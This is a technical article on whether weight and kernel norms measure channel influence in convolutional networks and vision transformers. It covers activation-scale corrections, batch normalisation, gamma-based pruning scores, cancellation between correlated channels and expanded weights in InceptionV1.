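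A small norm is more informative after equalisation. Nagel and colleagues noticed that several channels still had weights close to zero, and said that pruning them would hardly reduce accuracy. The product $r_1r_2$ doesn't change when we rescale a channel, so if it is small, both the incoming and the outgoing weights are small in the equalised network. In the original network, a channel with a small incoming range might have a large outgoing one.

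All these figures describe weights. For activations, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, cite earlier work that found a few features about 100 times larger than typical ones in language models above roughly 6 billion parameters. They describe these outliers as unique to large language models, so we shouldn't assume such large gaps in a vision network.

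### Weight norm times activation norm

The simplest repair is to multiply each weight norm by the typical size of the activations it acts on. Sun and colleagues do this in a pruning method called Wanda, which they motivate with an example much like that of A and B. Their score for the weight from input *i* to output *j* is

$$S_{ij}=|w_{ij}|\,\|X_i\|_2$$

where $X_i$ is the list of input *i*'s activations over a set of sample data. The score requires one pass through the network and no gradients.

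For a 1×1 kernel, this measures contribution exactly, and $S_{ij}^2/N$ is the mean squared contribution over a sample of *N* values. Like zero ablation, the score includes a channel's constant contribution as well as its variation. Replacing the norm with the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ leaves only the variation, and gives 0.09 for A and 0.30 for B in the original example.

We can make the same repair by rewriting the network before ranking its kernels. If we rescale every channel by $c_i=1/\sigma_i$, all channels have a standard deviation of 1, and the new kernel norms are $\sigma_i\|K_{ij}\|$. Ranking the kernels by these norms gives the same order as ranking the original kernels by weight times activation. For kernels larger than 1×1, this ranking still ignores correlations between neighbouring activations.

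Accounting for activation scale makes a large difference in language models. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA-7B without retraining. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% when they removed the smallest weights, and to 54.2% when they removed those with the lowest Wanda scores.

They also tested Wanda on two image classifiers, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer DeiT-B. They estimated the activation norms from 4,096 ImageNet images and pruned only the linear layers, which in ConvNeXt-B include the 1×1 convolutions. Again without retraining, Wanda preserved accuracy better than pruning by weight size alone in both networks, especially when they removed 70% or 80% of the weights.

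This is good evidence that activation scale matters in vision networks too, since the two scores differ only in the activation norm. But the result mixes comparisons between a neuron's inputs with comparisons between neurons, so it isn't quite a test of how to rank one neuron's inputs. In the language models, Sun and colleagues compared weights only with others that feed the same output. In the image classifiers, comparing all the weights in a layer worked slightly better, so they used that version to compare Wanda with weight size.

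The correction can also be made without images, by estimating activation scale from the weights of the layer below. *Lookahead* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the norm of the filter that produces its input channel and the norm of all the weights applied to its output channel. Rescaling either channel leaves the score unchanged.

When we rank the inputs of one neuron, the outgoing norm is the same for all of them, so the ranking depends only on each weight multiplied by the filter norm of its input channel. The filter norm substitutes for activation scale here, much as it did when Li and colleagues assumed that filters with small weights produce weak activations. This substitute is unreliable if the layer below has inputs on different scales, because its filter norms ignore those differences. It also can't account for how often a feature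 appears.

Even so, Park and colleagues' score improved on plain weight size. They pruned a fully connected ReLU network trained on handwritten digits and measured its accuracy before any retraining. With their score, the network kept its original accuracy until only 38% of the weights remained, compared with 54% for plain weight size. They also report better results after retraining on several convolutional networks, including VGG-19 and ResNets. Some of the gain may come from the outgoing norm, which wouldn't help to rank a single neuron's inputs. Including both the layer below and the layer above worked best in their tests. When they included only one, the layer below worked better if few weights remained, and the layer above worked better if many did.

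### Raw and corrected weights in vision transformers

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng tested a different correction. They studied three vision transformers: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. For each, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates some of the transformer's computations with a large set of features, which they call concepts. Only a few concepts are active at once. The transcoder's weights determine a raw weight between any two concepts in different layers.

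These raw weights can be large between concepts that are hardly ever active together. Chen, Li and Peng therefore multiply each one by the frequency with which both concepts are active:

$$\hat w_{s\to t}=\Pr(a_s>0\text{ and }a_t>0)\;w_{s\to t}$$

To test the result, they found the ten highest-scoring earlier concepts for each of 50 random ImageNet classes. They replaced those concepts' activations with their averages and measured accuracy. They repeated this with concepts chosen by raw weight, by co-activation alone, and at random.

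| Accuracy after replacing ten concepts | CLIP | DINO | Supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None replaced | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random concepts | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Highest co-activation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Highest raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Highest weight × co-activation | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Concepts with large raw weights mattered more than random ones in all three models. But removing concepts with large corrected weights did much more damage. In CLIP, it caused a loss of 38 points, compared with 12 for the raw weights. The product also did better than co-activation alone, so the weights and the data each added information missing from the other.

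In the random row, replacing randomly chosen concepts in CLIP raised accuracy by 6 points, so a 2-point difference between raw weights and co-activation probably means little. DINO's raw weights beat random choice by only 6 points, which is also a reason for caution. The large gaps in CLIP and the supervised transformer are more convincing.

This supports correcting weights with data, but it isn't direct evidence about activation scale. Co-activation measures how often two concepts are active together, not how strongly. If we doubled a concept's activations and halved its outgoing weights, without changing which concepts are active, its frequency would stay the same but its score would halve. The correction therefore handles rare features but not rescaling. The concepts are also learned approximations of a transformer's computation, whereas a convolutional kernel consists of weights the network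 itself uses, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to convolutional channels.

Research on language models suggests that raw weights are an imperfect guide to influence. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use transcoders, in which one feature's attribution to another is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. They found that many strong weights matched the connections that attribution revealed on relevant inputs, but they also cite earlier work in which weights averaged over a dataset often differed substantially from the raw ones. They therefore trust only weights that are far larger than the rest, and then run the model to check that the feature responds as expected from those weights. It makes sense to treat kernel norms with the same caution.

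### How to check a particular network

To check whether activation scale changes the norm ranking in a given network, we can run a few thousand images through it and record the standard deviation of each channel's activations. For mixed3a in InceptionV1, this gives 256 values. Multiplying each kernel norm by the standard deviation of its input channel gives a second ranking of every neuron's inputs, which we can compare with the first.

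How well the two agree depends on how widely the scales vary compared with the norms. Take logarithms, so that multiplying by $\sigma_i$ becomes adding log $\sigma_i$. For the inputs of one neuron, let $s_K$ be the standard deviation of the log norms, $s_\sigma$ that of the log activation scales, and *r* the correlation between the two. The correlation between the log norm and the log of the corrected score is

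$$\frac{s_K+r\,s_\sigma}{\sqrt{s_K^2+s_\sigma^2+2r\,s_Ks_\sigma}}$$

| Spread of scales ÷ spread of norms | Agreement if *r* = 0 | Agreement if *r* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

A negative *r* means that channels with large activations tend to have small outgoing weights. Arbitrary rescaling produces this pattern because it raises one as it lowers the other. If the scales vary half as much as the norms, the norm ranking is nearly right in either column. If they vary twice as much, the norm ranking reflects influence poorly, and with *r* = −0.5 it doesn't reflect influence at all.

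For kernels larger than 1×1, it is better to record the standard deviation of each contribution directly, which also accounts for correlations between neighbouring activations. We could then check the Distill diagrams by counting how many of each neuron's 50 largest-norm inputs are also among its 50 largest contributors. Two unrelated lists of 50 from the 256 channels of mixed3a would share about ten. For a neuron that rarely fires, we should repeat the comparison on the images that activate it, because a channel like A may rank low over the whole dataset but first on those images.

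## What batch normalisation does to a filter's norm

Measuring every channel's activation scale requires running images through the network. In a network with batch normalisation, much of this information is already stored alongside the weights, in each channel's mean and variance and its learned γ and β. But batch normalisation also removes the link between the size of a filter's weights and the size of its output, so the filter norm no longer measures the same thing as in a plain convolutional layer.

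### A filter can have any norm

Suppose we multiply all the weights in a filter by a positive number *c*. The convolution's output *x* becomes *cx*, its mean becomes *c*E[*x*], and its standard deviation grows by the same factor. Leaving out the small constant ε, batch normalisation then computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{cx-c\,\mathrm{E}[x]}{c\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]}}+\beta=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]}}+\beta$$

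If we multiply a filter's weights by a positive constant *c*, batch normalisation cancels the *c*, and the next layer receives exactly what it received before. Ioffe and Szegedy counted this as an advantage of their method because it makes training less sensitive to the scale of the weights. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, call a set of weights scale-invariant if multiplying it by any positive number leaves the loss unchanged. In a convolutional network this holds for each filter separately, so we can give a layer's filters any positive norms, ranked in any order, without changing the loss. Unlike the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, this requires no matching change to the next layer's kernels.

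In a trained network, batch normalisation uses a stored mean and variance. If we multiply a filter by 10 and leave these as they are, the output changes. To keep the output the same, we also have to multiply the stored mean by 10 and the stored variance by 100. This gives the same values as recomputing them with the scaled filter.

The constant ε breaks the invariance slightly. With ε = 0.00001, it reduces the variation in a channel's normalised output by less than a thousandth of a percent if the convolution's output has a standard deviation of 1, by 5% if the deviation is 0.01, and by 70% if it is 0.001. Arora and colleagues consider the effect negligible except in extreme cases, and suggest making the constant grow with the filter's norm to restore exact invariance. So a filter has to be tiny before its norm affects the size of its normalised output. Li and colleagues prune by filter norm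 on the grounds that small weights tend to produce weak activations, but this reasoning fails when batch normalisation follows the convolution.

### Folding the normalisation into the weights

At inference, batch normalisation amounts to a fixed linear step, as Ioffe and Szegedy note. Since the convolution is linear too, we can merge the two, which is called folding. The folded kernels and bias of output channel *j* are

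$$K'_{ij}=\frac{\gamma_j}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x_j]+\epsilon}}\,K_{ij},\qquad b'_j=\beta_j-\frac{\gamma_j\,\mathrm{E}[x_j]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x_j]+\epsilon}}$$

A plain convolution with these weights computes the same function as the original pair of layers. Take two filters, P and Q, both with γ = 1:

| Filter | Raw norm | Stored standard deviation | Folded norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
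| Q | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |

Folding changes P's norm from four times Q's to a quarter of Q's. Multiplying P's weights by 10 would raise its stored deviation to 40 but leave its folded norm at 0.5, so folding removes the arbitrary part of the norm.

The folded norm doesn't measure the size of the output either. With γ = 1, both channels leave the normalisation with a standard deviation of 1. Their folded norms differ because the inputs vary more along P's pattern of weights than along Q's. Before normalisation, P's output has a standard deviation of 4/2 = 2 per unit of norm and Q's has 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so Q needs larger folded weights to produce the same variation.

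Folding is more useful for comparing the neurons that one channel feeds. Suppose that channel A feeds P through a kernel with norm 1.2 and Q through a kernel with norm 0.3, and that A's activations are uncorrelated with one another and have a standard deviation of 0.5. The raw norms rank P first, but the folded norms are 0.3 for P and 1.2 for Q. A's contribution therefore has a standard deviation of 0.15 in P and 0.6 in Q, while the pre-activations of both neurons have a standard deviation of 1. If the other inputs are uncorrelated with A, then A accounts for 2% of the variance in P and 36% of the variance in Q.

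This solves a problem with the Distill lists of outputs, which compare weights into neurons that may have very different scales. If the γs differ, we should divide each kernel norm by the stored standard deviation alone, because including γ would again favour neurons with a large scale.

### Which rankings survive

Normalisation after a layer multiplies all the kernels of a filter by the same number, so the ranking of a single neuron's inputs is the same whether or not the normalisation is folded into the weights. That number can differ between filters, so comparing filters, or ranking kernels from many filters in a single list, requires folding first. The magnitude baseline that Hamblin and colleagues applied to ResNet18 and other networks uses such a list.

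Normalisation in the layer below instead sets the scales of the input channels. Before the ReLU, channel *i* has mean β_i and standard deviation |γ_i|. Suppose channel A has γ = 0.2, channel B has γ = 0.8 and both have β = 0. If the values are normally distributed, the ReLU reduces the standard deviations to 0.12 and 0.47. If the kernels applied to A and B have norms of 3 and 2, the channels' contributions have standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.93, ignoring correlations within a patch. Ranking by kernel norm puts A first, although B contributes more.

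If all the input channels had the same γ and β, batch normalisation would instead make the kernel norm more reliable, since equal activation scales are one of the conditions for a correct ranking. Suteu and Guo (2022), in *Receding Neuron Importances for Structured Pruning*, plotted these parameters for PyTorch's pretrained VGG-19 and ResNet-50 models. Almost all the γs lay between 0 and 1, and many of the βs were close to 0. This rules out very large scales for almost all channels, but γs between 0 and 1 can still differ tenfold from one channel to another.

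### What sets the raw norm

If the raw norm has no effect on the output, something else must determine the value it has at the end of training. Scale invariance is enough to work out what. Because the loss *L* is the same for **w** and *c***w**, its derivative with respect to *c* is zero, which at *c* = 1 means that

$$w\cdot\nabla L(w)=0$$

The gradient is always perpendicular to the filter. It also shrinks as the filter grows, because a step of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one. If **g** is the gradient for the same filter scaled to norm 1, then

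$$\nabla L(w)=\frac{g}{\|w\|}$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small batch of images at each step. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, one step takes **w** to (1 − ηλ)**w** − η∇*L*(**w**). The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the new squared norm is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w\|^2+\frac{\eta^2\|g\|^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

Weight decay shrinks the filter and the gradient lengthens it. For small ηλ, decay removes about 2ηλ‖**w**‖² per step. The norm stops changing when this equals what the gradient adds, which gives

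$$\|w\|^4=\frac{\eta\,\|g\|^2}{2\lambda}$$

where ‖**g**‖² now stands for its average over batches. A filter longer than this shrinks, because decay removes more and the gradient adds less, and a shorter one grows.

van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, derived a balance of this kind by assuming that training had converged. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, proved that the norm approaches this value under weaker conditions. The average size of **g** has to stay roughly constant for a while, but the filter itself can go on changing direction. They report that weight norms in standard training on ImageNet and MSCOCO, a dataset for object detection, agreed well with the theory.

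With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, a filter with ‖**g**‖ = 0.1 settles at a norm of 1.5, and one with ‖**g**‖ = 0.4 settles at 3.0. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold would double both norms, and raising the weight decay sixteenfold would halve them. All filters in a network usually share these settings, so the differences between their norms come from **g**.

This gives the raw norm a weak link to influence. A filter has a large **g** if turning it slightly would change the loss on a typical batch by a lot. In van Laarhoven's simplified model, **g** is proportional to γ, so a channel with four times the γ ends up with twice the norm, other things being equal. But **g** can also be large because different batches would turn the filter in conflicting directions, and the square root reduces a fourfold difference in sensitivity to a twofold difference in norm.

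Two experiments show how little the network depends on these norms. Hoffer, Banner and colleagues (2018), in *Norm matters*, trained a VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and set the norm of every filter by hand after each step. When the usual schedule would have cut the learning rate η by a factor of 10, they multiplied the norms by √10 instead. The filter turns at a rate proportional to η/‖**w**‖², so both changes slow it equally. Accuracy was similar throughout training, although the norms ended up much larger. Van Laarhoven rescaled the weights of a small network to norm 1 after every update, on the same dataset. The test error hardly depended on the weight decay, except when the decay was very strong. If every filter has a norm of 1, they can't be ranked by norm, even though some surely matter more than others.

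Without weight decay, nothing opposes the growth of filter norms. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that this growth reduced the effective learning rate tenfold over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data), which corresponds to norms about 3.2 times as large.

The optimiser matters as well. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived the balance for several optimisers by treating the updates as random noise, and found that the predictions held well in real training. For AdamW, a popular alternative to SGD, a filter with *C* weights settles near

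$$\|w\|=\sqrt{\frac{\eta C}{2\lambda}}$$

The norm a filter settles at doesn't depend on the gradient's size, because AdamW divides each update by it. All the filters in a convolutional layer have the same number of weights, so they approach the same norm, and the weak link between norm and influence disappears. Norms differ between layers mainly because their filters have different numbers of weights. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, a 3×3 filter over 256 input channels settles at 10.7, and a 1×1 filter over 64 input channels settles at 1.8.

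The norms in a finished network may also partly reflect gradients from before the last cut in the learning rate. For SGD with momentum α, Wan and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every (1 − α)/(4ηλ) steps. For ImageNet in batches of 256, with η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001 and α = 0.9, this takes half an epoch. After the learning rate has fallen to 0.001, it takes 50 epochs, which is often longer than the final stage of training. The bound is a worst case, so the norms may adjust faster than this.

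In a network trained for a long time with weight decay, a raw filter norm close to zero is good evidence that the channel is idle. If a channel has γ = 0, or if its ReLU never fires, its filter receives no gradient and weight decay shrinks it at every step. We can infer very little, however, from a norm that is half that of neighbouring filters.

### Scoring channels by gamma

Since γ sets the standard deviation of a channel's output before the ReLU, it is an obvious substitute for the filter norm. Network slimming, a pruning method from 2017, scores each channel by the absolute value of γ. According to Suteu and Guo, the method also adds an L1 penalty on the γs during training, which pushes every γ towards zero at the same rate, including those of important channels.

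Ye and colleagues give the fullest argument for moving from filter norms to γ. They reject what they call the "smaller-norm-less-informative assumption". Some pruning methods penalise filter norms during training and then delete the filters with small norms. If batch normalisation follows, training can satisfy the penalty by shrinking every filter towards zero without affecting the output, and a small norm then carries no information about the channel. But γ multiplies a value that the layer has already standardised, so changing γ changes the output.

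Their method takes an ordinary gradient step, then moves each γ towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. A channel with γ = 0 outputs the same value, max(β, 0), at every position of every image, whatever its filter's norm. We can therefore delete the channel and adjust the next layer to compensate. If β = 0.5 and the weights of the kernel into some neuron add up to 4, the channel was adding 2 to that neuron's pre-activation everywhere. After deleting the channel, we add 2 to the neuron's bias, or subtract 2 from the stored mean if the next layer has batch normalisation. The replacement is exact unless the next layer pads the image edges with zeros, and Ye and colleagues retrain the network briefly to correct that error.

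On CIFAR-10, a four-layer network's accuracy rose from 89.0% to 89.5% after it was cut from 1.99 million parameters to 310,000. A smaller version with 208,000 parameters reached 87.6%, compared with 86.3% for a network of 224,000 parameters trained from scratch. On ImageNet, ResNet-101's error rose from 23.6% to 25.4% after it was cut from 44.7 million parameters to 17.3 million.

These results show that γ works well as a score when training has pushed the unneeded γs to zero, but not that it beats the filter norm on the same network. Ye and colleagues compare their smaller ResNet-101 with a ResNet-34 that Li and colleagues pruned by filter norm to 19.3 million parameters, with an error of 27.8%. But the ResNet-34 had an error of 26.8% before pruning, so the scoring method can't explain the whole difference.

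Ranking channels by γ is less reliable in an ordinary pretrained network. Ye and colleagues observe that the γs of networks trained without their penalty often have unexpected scales. The rescaling symmetry also applies to γ, since we can double a channel's γ and β and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's function. Ye and colleagues argue that γ makes channels comparable across layers, but this seems too strong. Arora and colleagues point out that in networks with ReLUs, multiplying all the γs and βs of a layer by 10 has no effect on the network's function if the next layer also has batch normalisation.

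### Why beta matters too

A channel's output after the ReLU also depends on β. If the normalised values follow a normal distribution, the channel's average output is

$$m=\beta\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\gamma|}\right)+|\gamma|\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\gamma|}\right)$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below a given point. Three channels with γ = 1 would all tie in a ranking by γ, but they behave very differently:

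| β | Share of positions where it fires | Average output | Average output when it fires | Standard deviation of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.0085 | 0.37 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.01 | 2.06 | 0.98 |

Moving β from 0 to −2 cuts the average output by a factor of 47.

In *Batch Normalization Tells You Which Filter is Important*, Kim and colleagues (2021) propose scoring a channel by the expected size of its output, which can be calculated from γ and β without any images. For ReLUs, they found that averaging only over the positions where the channel fires worked better. The same change in β lowers that average by a factor of only 2.1. Which average to use depends on whether a channel that seldom fires should count for less. Ranking a neuron's inputs by the variance of their contributions requires the standard deviation, which falls by a factor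 of 7.7 and doesn't credit the channel with β = 2 for its large constant output.

This gives a way to correct a kernel-norm ranking without images. The variance of the output is

$$(\beta^2+\gamma^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\gamma|}\right)+\beta|\gamma|\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\gamma|}\right)-m^2$$

and we can multiply each kernel norm by the square root of this value for its input channel. The correction assumes that the channel goes straight from the normalisation through a ReLU to the next convolution. In a ResNet, skip connections add other values to many channels first, so γ and β no longer determine their scale.

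The formula also assumes that pre-activations are normally distributed. Oh and colleagues checked one layer of a ResNet-56 with 100 images and found a close fit. Hoffer and colleagues attribute normality to each pre-activation being the sum of many inputs. This is a better explanation than the batch size, which Oh and colleagues give, because a larger batch only makes the histogram smoother. A neuron that detects a rare pattern may still have more large values than a normal distribution predicts, and the formula would then understate its output.

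Oh and colleagues' score did well in their tests before any retraining. When they removed a fifth of the filters from each layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at about 90% with their score and fell to about 80% with γ alone, which is the score network slimming uses. Network slimming is meant for networks trained with a penalty on γ, so it may have been at a disadvantage here. In MobileNetV2, they pruned only the 3×3 depthwise layers. Removing 10–15% of the filters left accuracy more than 30 points higher when they chose the filters by their score than when they used L1 norm or a gradient score. Removing the 1% of filters with the highest scores lowered accuracy from 72% to about 10%.

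Retraining hid most of these differences. At the lighter of two pruning levels, the retrained MobileNetV2 reached 71.6% with their score, 71.5% with the L1 norm and 71.4% with random selection. Even when they removed the highest-scoring filters first, the network recovered to 70.6%. The results before retraining are therefore much better evidence of which filters the original network relied on.

### Which networks this affects

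Unlike InceptionV1, later Inception networks have batch normalisation. Ioffe and Szegedy added it to a modified version of Inception and removed local response normalisation, which they found the network no longer needed. Arora and colleagues name ResNet, DenseNet and a 2017 version of Inception among the architectures that use batch normalisation. The MobileNets use it too. AlexNet and the original VGG networks don't, but VGG also comes in versions that do, including the VGG-19 that Suteu and Guo examined. A network's name therefore isn't always enough to tell whether it uses batch normalisation, and it is safer to check its list of layers. Even the list can mislead, because a copy prepared for fast inference may have the normalisation folded into its weights.

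Many newer image networks, including vision transformers and ConvNeXt, use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. It computes the mean and standard deviation over the channels for a single image, so all the channels share one divisor. As van Laarhoven notes, the output then stays the same only if we scale all the layer's weights together.

Suppose a layer has 100 channels of equal size with means near zero, and we multiply one filter by 10. The shared divisor rises by a factor of about 1.4, so that filter's channel becomes about 7 times as large as before and the others shrink by about 30%. Under batch normalisation, the outputs would not have changed. Filter norms within a layer therefore still affect the relative sizes of the channels, though each channel's learned γ does too, and comparing norms between layers remains unreliable. The divisor also changes from image to image,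 so we can't fold it into the weights, and we have to run images through the network to find its activation scales.

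## Cancellation, correlated channels and small weights

A kernel norm corrected for activation scale, whether from images or from γ and β, can still be wrong, because large terms can cancel and small ones can add up, both within a kernel and between a neuron's input channels. The norm misses both effects because it squares each weight separately. To isolate these errors, we assume from here on that every channel has the same activation scale σ.

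### Kernels with equal norms and different patterns

A 3×3 kernel with nine weights of 1/3 has an L2 norm of 1, and so does an edge kernel whose columns contain −0.408, 0 and +0.408. On a patch of all 1s, the uniform kernel outputs 3 and the edge kernel outputs 0. If only the right-hand column of the patch is 1 and the rest is 0, the uniform kernel outputs 1 and the edge kernel outputs 1.22.

How much this matters over a dataset depends on how smooth the input channel is. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring cells is 0.8, and that it shrinks by another factor of 0.8 with each further step across or down. Four kernels with a norm of 1 then compare like this:

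| Kernel | Output on a map of ones | Standard deviation of contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nine weights of 1/3 | 3 | 2.5σ |
| Single weight of 1 | 1 | 1.0σ |
| Edge kernel | 0 | 0.95σ |
| Checkerboard of +1/3 and −1/3 | 0.33 | 0.36σ |

The contributions differ sevenfold although the norms are equal. The checkerboard kernel loses the most to cancellation because its weights change sign between adjacent positions, where activations are most alike. The edge kernel loses less because it subtracts columns that are two steps apart.

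A channel that contributes less isn't always less interesting. An edge-detecting neuron gets its selectivity from its edge kernels, even if a uniform kernel from another channel changes its pre-activation more.

*Visualizing Weights* describes a quick way to see whether a neuron's kernels share a pattern. The researcher uses non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce all the input channels to three components, then displays them as the red, green and blue of one small image. If the kernels are a mixture of uniform and edge-like patterns, measuring the contributions is better than comparing norms.

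### Channels that rise and fall together

Suppose two input channels are identical, and a neuron applies 1×1 kernels to them with weights of +1 and −1. Both kernels may rank near the top by norm, but their contributions cancel on every image. Removing either one alone would change the pre-activation a great deal, so single ablations would also rank both highly.

Real channels are rarely identical. If their correlation is *r*, the standard deviation of the joint contribution is σ√(2(1 − *r*)), or 0.45σ when *r* is 0.9. The remaining signal may still be useful. For example, if one channel responds to dogs and another to dogs and cats, subtracting the first from the second leaves a cat detector.

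Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found near-total cancellation between two inputs to a feature in a trained network. The feature fires at line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and position also reaches it through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier parts of the text. When the researchers plotted the two inputs against each other, the slope was −0.993, so one fell by almost exactly as much as the other rose. Their sum was roughly constant and never exceeded about 30% of what the feature needs to fire, even though the large positive weights suggest that the feature tracks position. The weights that mattered most were negative ones from spaces and similar characters, along with a small positive weight from the line break itself.

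Correlation can also make small weights matter more than a large one. If *n* channels each have a weight of *w*, and every pair has a correlation of *r*, the variance of their joint contribution is

$$n\,w^2\sigma^2\,\big(1+(n-1)\,r\big)$$

Twenty uncorrelated channels with weights of 0.1 give a standard deviation of 0.45σ, less than half that of one channel with a weight of 1. With a correlation of 0.5 they give 1.45σ, although each still ranks far below the channel with the large weight. At that correlation, it takes 14 such channels to exceed the large-weight channel's standard deviation, and more than 100 if they are uncorrelated.

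The inputs to InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors come in families of this kind. *Visualizing Weights* lists the five neurons that contribute most to each of the two input clusters. Their loadings range from 0.93 to 0.55 in the high-frequency cluster and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the low-frequency one. No neuron dominates either cluster, and since the members respond to similar textures, their activations are probably correlated. Ranking whole clusters is therefore better than ranking individual channels.

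One way to take account of correlation is to score each input by how its contribution varies with the neuron's whole pre-activation:

$$s_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c_i,z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

The pre-activation is the sum of the contributions, so these scores add up to 1, and a family's score is the sum of its channels' scores. If the neuron's inputs are the twenty channels with a correlation of 0.5 and one channel that has a weight of 1 and is uncorrelated with them, the family scores 68% and the single channel 32%. The identical channels with weights of +1 and −1 both score zero if they are uncorrelated with the other inputs, but we can't safely delete just one of them, because nothing would then cancel the other.

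### Expanded weights and the boundary detectors

Cancellation is harder to notice when the connection of interest runs through more than one layer. Researchers summarise such a connection with expanded weights. For two 1×1 layers with weights $V_{im}$ from input *i* to middle channel *m*, and $K_{mj}$ from *m* to neuron *j*, these are

$$E_{ij}=\sum_m V_{im}\,K_{mj}$$

In practice, researchers compute them as gradients through the network, after removing each non-linear step or replacing it with the closest linear one. *Visualizing Weights* notes that researchers can do this without knowing how the software stores the weights.

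The main use of expanded weights is to skip InceptionV1's narrow 1×1 layers, or bottlenecks. Bottleneck channels carry so much compressed information that they often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a list of a neuron's strongest bottleneck inputs hard to interpret. Expanded weights can also simplify a longer chain. Neuron 208 in mixed3b takes input from several detectors of black-and-white regions, and multiplying the weights through to the layer before those detectors shows that together they detect an absence of colour in the centre.

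But the product ignores the ReLUs in between, which can make real influence disappear. Let *L* and *R* be the activations of a high-frequency channel on the left and right of some region. One high-low frequency detector computes max(*L* − *R*, 0), and its mirror image computes max(*R* − *L*, 0). A boundary detector that responds to either kind of transition adds them:

$$\max(L-R,0)+\max(R-L,0)=|L-R|$$

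The output is 1 if *L* is 1 and *R* is 0, or the reverse, and 0 if they are equal. It depends entirely on the high-frequency channel. But without the ReLUs, the sum is (*L* − *R*) + (*R* − *L*) = 0, so every expanded weight is zero.

In InceptionV1, neuron 89 in conv2d2 strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors that feed the boundary detector mixed3b 345. *Visualizing Weights* found that this influence cancels out in the expanded weights between neuron 89 and the boundary detector, because neuron 89 excites the detector in some contexts and inhibits it in others.

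Gradients on actual images reveal the connection if we don't average them too early. In the example, the gradient of the output with respect to *L* is +1 when the left side is active and −1 when the right side is, so it averages to zero. The activation times the gradient is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its average is positive. *Visualizing Weights* suggests looking for the largest gradient that any input can produce between two neurons, or factoring the gradients from many images into a few typical cases.

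We could also add up the absolute values of the products, as Gonon and colleagues do for other reasons. That total can't vanish through cancellation, but it overstates influence when the cancellation is real. For example, if both middle neurons were always active, the high-frequency channel would have no influence on the boundary detector. Ranking one layer at a time avoids the problem, since neuron 89 has large kernels into the high-low frequency detectors, and those detectors have large kernels into neuron 345. It is safest to use expanded weights only where a bottleneck makes layer-by-layer ranking impractical, and to check the result on images.

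### The long tail and neurons with several meanings

Suppose that 50 of a neuron's 256 inputs have a kernel norm of 1 and the other 206 have a norm of 0.3. If the contributions are uncorrelated and the kernels are 1×1, the 206 small-norm inputs together supply 27% of the variance in the pre-activation. Each supplies less than 0.2%, so there is no obvious one to study first.

Some of the tail may belong to features that the network spreads over many neurons, such as those Gorton found in InceptionV1 in 2024 using sparse autoencoders. One neuron Gorton studied, mixed3b 359, responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split most of the neuron's activity into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the method, and trained two more autoencoders that enforced sparsity more strongly. The double-curve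 feature grew weaker and the single-curve features grew stronger, as one would expect if the neuron combines two separate detectors.

Ranking this neuron's inputs by norm would mix the inputs of both detectors. The same applies to mixed3b 376, a boundary detector that prefers fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one, both with the same orientation.

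Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't estimate how common they are. But autoencoders trained on all of mixed3b suggest that many features are spread across the layer's parallel branches, which use different kernel sizes. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so the curve circuit, the best-known circuit in InceptionV1, may be unusually easy to read from individual neurons. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* describes a feature in the later layer mixed4c that is classed as specialised in the 5×5 branch but had only about 40% of its norm there.

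Researchers can also compute weights between features by multiplying each kernel by its two neurons' shares in the two features and adding the results. Each pair of features then has its own kernel and norm. This solves the problem of mixed lists, but it introduces large weights that serve no purpose.

### Interference weights

A layer with more features than neurons can't connect them all independently. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the resulting unwanted connections interference weights. They trained a small network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, and the other 9,900 weights would be zero.

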